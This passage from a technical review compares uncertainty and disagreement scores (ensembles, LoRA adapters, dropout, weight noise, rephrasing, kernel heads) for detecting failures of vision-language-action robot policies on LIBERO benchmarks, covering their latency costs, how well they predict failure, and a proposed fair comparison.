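| Full ensemble, two members | 4 GPU-hours, then 35 min per update (M) | 1.2 GB (M) | 1 vision-language pass, 1–4 velocity evaluations | 32–89 ms (M) |
| LoRA adapter as second member | At least 23 min per update (C) | 0.02 GB (C) | Same as full ensemble | 33–91 ms (C) |
| Monte Carlo dropout, five runs | None if the policy was trained with dropout | Almost none (C) | 5 complete runs | 850 ms (C) |
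| Weight noise, one copy | None, apart from choosing the noise strength | 1.1 GB (C) | 1 vision-language pass, 1 velocity evaluation | 29 ms (M) |
| Rephrasing, 20 wordings | None | Almost none (C) | 20 complete runs | 3.4 s (C) |
| Kernel head (KV-CTX) | 1 min per update (M) | 2.2 GiB in total, including the policy (M) | None | Under 100 ms (C) |
| Detector trained on failures (SAFE) | Small network, plus recorded failures | Almost none (C) | None | Under 1 ms (M) |

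The number of passes depends on both how a method creates its members and how it compares them. Five noisy copies that each generate a complete chunk, as in Lee and Har's main experiments, would take about as long as five dropout runs. A single dropout version that only evaluates velocities would take about as long as the noisy copy in the table. Rephrasing takes the longest, but Zollo and Zemel use it only once, before the robot moves.

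A single-policy score can also be slow. CoMP needs 3.4 seconds per decision with SmolVLA, far more time than adding a second trained member to an ensemble would take. *SCALE* needs only one forward pass, during which it uses the policy's uncertainty to adjust how the policy processes images and chooses actions.

### Ways to cut the cost

Batching saves the most time where memory is the bottleneck. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* reports that memory is the bottleneck for the action part on all the hardware it examined, so extra noise samples add little time. Römer and colleagues found that drawing eight samples instead of one added only 17 ms. In AAC, generating 20 chunks took only 8.5 times as long as generating one.

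Separately trained members benefit less from batching than adapters do, because the card has to read each member's weights. On most cards, arithmetic is the bottleneck in the vision-language part, so batching adapters would save little there. But the Jetson Thor's memory is slow enough to limit that part too, which makes adapters more attractive on a robot that carries its own computer.

A second graphics card could remove almost all of the added delay, though the robot would need power and space for it. The second card would run the comparison member's vision-language pass while the first generates the chunk. At s = 0.8, the first card sends the partly generated chunk to the second and still has two evaluations left, which take about 28 ms. The second card needs 14 ms for its evaluation, plus the transfer time. By the same calculation, one extra card could handle three comparison members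 and finish about 10 to 15 ms after the policy.

Reducing the number of flow steps speeds up the policy. In *From Pixels to Actions*, going from ten steps to two cut a run from 283 to 148 ms, which saved more time than a second member added in Römer and colleagues' tests. But a two-step policy is evaluated only at s = 0 and s = 0.5, and VFD is most informative near the end of generation. A designer could mix the finished chunk with fresh noise to produce a point at s = 0.8, then evaluate both members there. This requires one more evaluation of the acting policy.

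Fewer steps can also change the actions without changing the success rate. In one *vla.cpp* test, using one step instead of four changed some action values by as much as 0.93, yet the policy succeeded in 99 of 100 runs. A threshold fitted with ten steps may therefore be wrong for a faster version of the same policy.

The robot could also score only some of its chunks. Scoring every second chunk halves the average scoring time per chunk but delays some alarms by another chunk. It might be better to compute a single-policy score that takes little compute for every chunk, and run the second member only when that score is high. If this happened for one chunk in five, the average time for a two-member comparison would fall from 89 to 18 ms per chunk. The robot would still have to allow the full 89 ms whenever the comparison runs, and it would miss failures where the single-policy score stays low.

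Distillation moves the comparison between ensemble members to the training stage. An engineer runs the full ensemble on many recorded observations, then trains a small network to predict the disagreement from one policy's features. The robot runs only the policy and the small network, which could be as fast as the detector in SAFE. At 4.7 seconds per observation, scoring 10,000 observations would take about 13 GPU-hours, though the one-way score would need only about four. Choosing the observations is harder. The members mostly agree on the demonstrations, so these would provide few examples of high disagreement. The training data would also need unfamiliar scenes, and the network's prediction could still be wrong on scenes unlike any in that data, where the robot needs the estimate.

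## Whether disagreement predicts failure

Even if a robot can compute an uncertainty score in time, the score is worth computing only if it helps predict failure. A high score might mean that the demonstrations covered the task poorly, that the current situation is unfamiliar, or that this run will fail. People choosing which demonstrations to collect need to know about coverage, but a failure alarm has to identify the individual runs that will fail.

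A good AUROC doesn't show which of these claims is true. Suppose a policy succeeds in 90 of 100 runs on an easy task and 10 of 100 on a hard one, and an uncertainty score is high for every run on the hard task and low for every run on the easy task, with no variation within a task. With ties counted as half, the score's AUROC over all 200 runs is 0.90. Within either task it is 0.5, because failed and successful runs have the same score.

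### Counting demonstrations

Keller and colleagues tested how well coverage alone predicts task success by giving each LIBERO-10 task the score 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of demonstrations of that task in the training data. This score ignores both the policy and the images, but its rank correlation with task success averaged 0.82, at least as high as that of any uncertainty score in the comparison. The table shows the correlations before SmolVLA received new demonstrations and after ten rounds of randomly chosen ones.

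| Score | Before new demonstrations | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration count | 0.94 | 0.70 (calculated) |
| KV-CTX (kernel head, one policy) | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| VFD (two policies) | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| GU (two policies) | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| ACE (samples from one policy) | 0.72 | 0.15 |

At the start, the policy had trained on three of the ten tasks. It usually succeeded on those and almost never on the other seven, so a score only had to separate these two groups of tasks. Even ACE did this fairly well, because the policy's sampled actions varied more on the tasks it had never seen. Once every task had some demonstrations, ACE lost most of its correlation with success.

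Of the nine learned scores, those that followed the demonstration count more closely also followed success more closely. The correlation between these two degrees of closeness was above 0.99 at the start and 0.94 after ten rounds. Velocity-field disagreement (VFD) is still useful when the demonstrations can't be counted, as with a new scene or an unlabelled task. But the rank correlation of 0.71 that Römer and colleagues reported for VFD is evidence about coverage, and is little help in predicting which runs will fail.

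### Differences within a task

To study differences within tasks, Keller and colleagues ran the policy three times from each of 50 starting positions per task. This let them divide the variation in outcomes into three parts.

| Where outcomes vary | Before new demonstrations | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Between tasks | 71–76% | 27–37% |
| Between starting positions of one task | 3–7% | 20–25% |
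| Between repeated runs from one position | About 20% (calculated) | 44% |

After ten rounds, the AUROC for predicting failure within a task was 0.61 for KV-DEC (the best kernel head), 0.57 for KV-CTX, 0.55 for VFD and 0.54 for GU. The 95% interval for VFD runs from 0.51 to 0.60, so it ranks starting positions only slightly better than chance.

Chance differences between runs only partly explain why the scores don't predict failure better. By these figures, starting positions account for about a third of the variation in success within a task, the same share as if success probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1. With that even spread, scoring each position by its exact success probability would give an AUROC of 0.83. The real distribution may differ, but there seems to be much more to predict than the scores capture.

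A comparison with trial runs supports the same conclusion. Keller and colleagues ranked the positions by how much better a stronger policy did in a single run, then measured the benefit of referring positions to that policy in other runs. This ranking gave a normalized gain of 0.27, compared with 0.11 for KV-DEC and 0.07 for VFD.

The two kinds of score also rank positions differently within a task. The rank correlation between KV-CTX and VFD was 0.81 over all positions at the start, but only 0.25 to 0.27 within tasks. The outcomes are too noisy to show which is more accurate.

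### Controlled changes to the input

LIBERO's standard starting positions differ little, so Keller and colleagues altered the policies' inputs to create larger differences. They trained new SmolVLA policies on all ten tasks and ran them from ten positions per task, with unaltered inputs and with 12 alterations. The policies succeeded in 79% of unaltered runs and 58% of altered ones. Success fell to zero with a black wrist-camera image, to 13% with strong paraphrases and to 27% with synonyms for the objects. Other alterations, such as slightly dimmer light, did not reduce success.

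In this test, the AUROC for predicting failure within a task was 0.79 for KV-DEC, 0.76 for KV-CTX and 0.75 for VFD. The scores therefore predict failure much better when the situations within a task differ in ways the policy can observe.

Some of the improvement may arise because the scores reflect the kind of alteration, much as the earlier scores reflected the task. A black image is easy to detect, and every run with one failed. The test supports the claim that scores rise in unfamiliar situations and that policies often fail there. It doesn't establish whether the scores predict which runs with the same paraphrase will fail.

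### Scores taken during a run

These results all use scores computed from the first observation, which is the same for every repeat from one position, so the scores can't explain the 44% of variation between repeats. Later observations can, because the runs diverge. If the gripper closes on the cup in one run and misses it in another, the next images show the difference. A score with a low AUROC at the start may therefore still detect failures well during the run.

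Keller and colleagues tested whether the scores respond to events during a run. They changed something at step 100 and compared the scores over the next 50 steps with those from the same steps of an unaltered run. The average AUROC for detecting the change was 0.80 for KV-CTX, 0.79 for KV-DEC and 0.76 for VFD. VFD's AUROC was 0.90 when the target object disappeared, but only 0.58 when the main camera moved slightly and 0.63 when the words "do not" were added to the instruction. They used two starting positions per task and did not test whether the scores predicted failures.

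Most studies of failure detection combine runs from several tasks, so some of their AUROC may come from differences between tasks. Lee and Har, for example, computed one AUROC for each LIBERO-PRO suite of ten tasks. Tests on a single task avoid this problem, but they are few and their results vary. VFD missed most failures on Push-T. Weight noise did well on one real-robot task, but that test included only 20 failures and no correction for run length.

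A detector's accuracy also depends on how it combines the scores from one run. *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied the entropy of OpenVLA's action tokens, which is a single-policy score. Successful runs contained harmless stretches of high entropy, for example during small adjustments, while failed runs often had low entropy except for a brief spike. The average entropy over a run had an AUROC of 0.468 on LIBERO-10, slightly worse than chance.

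Averaging a run's scores can hide a failure. If a failed run has 49 chunks that score 1 and one that scores 11, its average is 1.2, lower than that of a successful run that scores 1.3 throughout. Taking the maximum would rank these two runs correctly, but Tang and colleagues found that the maximum did even worse than the average, because successful runs have brief spikes too. Their score takes the highest average over a window of steps and gives more weight to moments when the arm keeps reversing direction. With settings tuned on labelled runs, it had the highest AUROC in three of four suites.

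Disagreement may also fail to show when a run is about to go wrong. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, covered part of each camera image, which cut OpenVLA's success from 57% to 17%. In the failed runs, they then tried to distinguish the last 15 steps before the failure from earlier ones. Disagreement between actions for slightly shifted copies of the image had an AUROC of 0.496, compared with 0.972 for a linear classifier trained on the policy's internal activations.

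The comparison gives the classifier an advantage, because Mahato and Ren fitted and tested it on the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. When they shifted the images instead of covering them, its AUROC fell to 0.689. Despite its high AUROC on covered images, it also raised 3.3 false alarms per run when the images were unaltered. The result for disagreement comes from altered images, and different versions of the model might behave differently.

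### When all members make the same mistake

The error of an ensemble has a part that disagreement can reveal and a part that it can't. If M members predict actions a_k with mean ā, and the correct action is a*, then

(1/M) Σ (a_k − a*)² = (1/M) Σ (a_k − ā)² + (ā − a*)²

The left side is the members' average squared error. The first term on the right is their disagreement, and the second is the squared error of their mean prediction. Suppose the correct action is 1 and two members predict −0.1 and 0.1. Their average squared error is 1.01, but their disagreement is only 0.01.

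Robot demonstrations can easily lead to such shared mistakes. If an object is in nearly the same place in every demonstration, each ensemble member can fit the data by memorising the movement. When someone moves the object, they may all reach for the old place.

Keller and colleagues recorded a likely case when they moved the target object 10 cm in the starting scene for two separately fine-tuned SmolVLA policies. The wrist-camera features of one policy detected the change with an AUROC of 0.92, compared with only 0.69 for VFD. The new position was therefore visible to that policy, but the two policies often planned movements about as similar as before.

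Copies of one policy with noise added to their weights can also agree with each other when the policy fails. In Lee and Har's tests, weight noise detected failures poorly on the Object suite with changed positions, where π0.5 failed in 79% of runs. On the Spatial suite, also with changed positions, weight noise had an AUROC of 0.961 and detected the failure in which the arm put a bowl down at the plate's old location. A memorised movement therefore doesn't guarantee that the copies agree. The low score on the Object suite is consistent with the copies sharing a shortcut, but Lee and Har do not show what each copy planned in those runs.

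Adding more members of the same kind would not solve this, because the second term remains however many there are. Demonstrations with more varied object positions would help more, because a single memorised movement would no longer fit the data.

### When disagreement does no harm

Ensemble members can also disagree when each one's action would complete the task. For example, one member may always pass an obstacle on the left and another always on the right. An alarm triggered by this disagreement would stop a robot that was about to succeed.

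Keller and colleagues documented a modest case of this, in which harmless image noise also raised VFD, with an AUROC of 0.59 against unaltered images. The false alarms in Römer and colleagues' LIBERO-Plus test are stronger evidence of the problem. VFD flagged about a third of the successful runs there, although the results do not show how many of these alarms came from harmless differences between the members and how many from difficulties the policy overcame.

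Raising the threshold for disagreement would reduce false alarms but miss more failures. A one-centimetre difference between predictions hardly matters while the arm crosses open space but can ruin a grasp. A designer could therefore give more weight to differences near contact with an object, but choosing the weights would require knowledge of the task or recorded failures.

### Does disagreement fade as models grow?

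If larger networks learn more similar functions, ensembles could become less informative as policies grow. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, calls this effect epistemic uncertainty collapse. It is easiest to see when each ensemble member is itself an average of M networks. The variance between members is then 1/M of the variance between single networks, so averaging 64 networks reduces it to 1/64, even where there are no data.

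Kirsch grouped 24 image classifiers into progressively larger ensemble members, from 24 single networks to two members of 12 networks each. As the members grew, they disagreed less on unfamiliar images, and the AUROC for recognising those images fell modestly. He suggests that a wide network behaves similarly because its layers average over many units. Consistent with this, ensembles of ten networks trained on handwritten digits disagreed less as the networks became wider, while their accuracy stayed about the same. He also recovered much of the lost disagreement by extracting ten smaller networks from one wide one. He acknowledges that this fits the explanation but doesn't prove it.

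Disagreement can shrink without becoming worse at detecting failures. In the digit experiment, the AUROC for recognising images of clothing rose slightly with width. Detection could get worse if scores shrink more in unfamiliar situations than in familiar ones, and a new threshold could not correct that. Kirsch cites other experiments with a harder set of images, in which detection got much worse.

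*On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) also reports that disagreement collapses as networks become more complex, but does not establish the cause. It proposes training the ensemble with a loss that makes members favour different classes, which restored the expected pattern in small classifiers. The method would have to be redesigned for a robot policy with continuous actions, which has no classes.

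The best evidence about large models comes from language models. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) compared pairs of models of many sizes and found that disagreement falls as N^(−γ), where N is the number of parameters and γ is between about 0.08 and 0.20. A tenfold increase in size therefore reduces disagreement by 17% to 37%.

The members' avoidable error can also be split, much as in the formula for actions, into disagreement, which combining the members removes, and the error that remains. The remaining error fell faster as models grew, with an exponent of 0.240 in one model family, compared with 0.162 for disagreement. At those rates, if disagreement made up 20% of the avoidable error at one size, it would make up about 23% at ten times that size. At larger sizes, disagreement was also a better predictor of where a model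 would do badly than the model's own entropy. These results suggest that disagreement shrinks slowly with size and remains useful, although the estimated shares depend on how much of the error is unavoidable.

A shared training history reduced disagreement far more than size did. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues split the members halfway through training, the members disagreed about 63% less than fully independent models. By extrapolation, members trained separately for only the last tenth of training would disagree about 82% less. Training LoRA adapters from a late checkpoint reduced disagreement by a further factor of two to four compared with full training from the same checkpoint.

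Members of a VLA ensemble usually share nearly all of their training, so they probably disagree much less than independently pretrained policies would. However, fine-tuning on new robot data may separate members more than continued training on the same text does. The language-model results also mainly concern the size of disagreement, and disagreement among Römer and colleagues' fine-tuned SmolVLA members still ranked tasks well.

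A theoretical objection to using disagreement as an uncertainty estimate applies to models of any size. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that if the training objective determines a single predictor, disagreement falls to zero as training continues, while the true epistemic uncertainty can remain positive. If the data leave the predictor partly undetermined, disagreement depends on the scale α of the random starting weights. The variance is wrong by a factor of (α/τ)² compared with a Bayesian model whose prior has standard deviation τ, so doubling α would quadruple the variance even with the same data. The factor is the same for every observation, so it doesn't change how observations rank by variance.

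None of the VLA experiments by Römer and colleagues, Keller and colleagues, Lee and Har or Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues varied a policy's size while keeping its design and training the same. The closest evidence comes from Römer and colleagues' three policies, where VFD's correlation with task success was highest for the smallest policy and lowest for the largest. The policies also differ in architecture and training, so comparing three of them can't show that size was the cause.

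### Why published results cannot be ranked

The table lists results from several studies that a reader might want to compare.

| Study | Score | Policy | Test | Data for threshold or training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Römer and colleagues | VFD | SmolVLA | LIBERO-Plus, six kinds of change | 20 successes per task | Balanced accuracy 0.79 |
| Lee and Har | Weight noise | π0.5 | LIBERO-PRO, 12 suites | 50 successes per suite | Balanced accuracy 0.76 |
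| Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues | CoMP-UKF | π0.5 | Nine unseen LIBERO-90 tasks | 20 successes | Balanced accuracy 0.79 |
| *SAFE* | Trained detector | π0 | Three unseen LIBERO-10 tasks | Successes and failures on seven tasks | AUROC 0.73 |
| Keller and colleagues | VFD, first observation | SmolVLA | LIBERO-10, within tasks | None | AUROC 0.55 |

The two VFD results differ greatly, but the method may be equally good in both cases, because the tests evaluate different things and use different measures. Balanced accuracy also depends on the calibration runs that set the threshold.

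Even with one policy and one measure, the choice of test suite can affect the result more than the choice of method. In Lee and Har's experiments, the AUROC of ACE ranged from 0.428 on the Object suite with changed positions to 0.951 on the Goal suite with altered objects. Averaged over all 12 suites, the gap between ACE and weight noise was only 0.023. A study of different suites could easily have ranked the two methods the other way round.

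The number of failures varies just as much. π0.5 failed in 11 of 500 runs (2.2%) on the Spatial suite with altered objects and in 89% of runs on LIBERO-10 tasks with changed positions. Averaging the AUROCs gives both suites the same weight, although the AUROC for the first is much less certain.

Several studies report ACE, but it is a poor common yardstick across policies because it depends on how a policy's samples vary. VFD's balanced accuracy was 0.04 higher than ACE's on LIBERO-Plus, and weight noise's was 0.05 higher than ACE's on LIBERO-PRO. Because the two tests used different policies, these similar margins do not show that a noisy copy is as good as a trained second member.

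### A comparison that could settle the question

No published study seems to compare full ensembles, LoRA ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and rephrased instructions on the same VLA. LoRA ensembles and dropout apparently haven't even been tested separately on a large policy. A fair comparison could record one policy's runs and compute every score afterwards from the same observations. That policy would need to be fine-tuned with dropout, because otherwise applying dropout to compute the score would degrade its predictions. Dropout would be off whenever the policy controls the robot.

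All methods should have the same computing time per chunk. They could also use the same formula, such as the velocity difference at one late flow time, so that only the source of the members differs. For SmolVLA on the hardware of Römer and colleagues, each comparison takes one vision-language pass and one velocity evaluation, or about 39 ms. A budget of 160 ms would allow four comparison members of any kind, whether fine-tuned policies, adapters, dropout patterns, rephrasings or copies with weight noise.

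Training time should be compared separately. In the time it takes to update two full members, an engineer could train about three adapters at most. Dropout and rephrasing require no additional members to train, so the results should show how much accuracy each extra GPU-hour adds. The comparison should also include a kernel head, to test whether comparing versions is necessary.

The main result should be the AUROC computed within each task and kind of change, then averaged. Predicting failure from a task's number of demonstrations would then score exactly 0.5, because that number is constant within a task. To remove the effect of run length, the test should compare scores at the same time step, among runs that have not yet succeeded or visibly failed. The changes should include harmless ones, such as mild image noise, and ones where the predictions being compared may all rely on the same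 shortcut, such as moved objects. Thresholds should be set using only successful runs in unaltered scenes, as they would be in practice.

The experiment needs repeated runs. With ten tasks, 50 starting positions per task and four runs from each position, there would be 2,000 runs for each kind of change. If half of them fail, an AUROC of 0.6 within one task has a standard error of about 0.04, and the average over ten tasks has one of about 0.013. These errors would be somewhat larger if runs from the same position have similar outcomes, but a difference of 0.05 between two methods should still be detectable. The experiment should also repeat the training with several seeds, because one pair of ensemble members may happen to disagree more than another.

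Running the same test on a small and a large version of one policy would show whether disagreement decreases as the policy gets larger. If an ensemble of fully fine-tuned members had a clearly higher AUROC than adapters, dropout, rephrasing and the kernel head within the same time budget, the extra training would be justified for failure detection. If the kernel head matched the ensemble, a robot would not need a second version of its policy.
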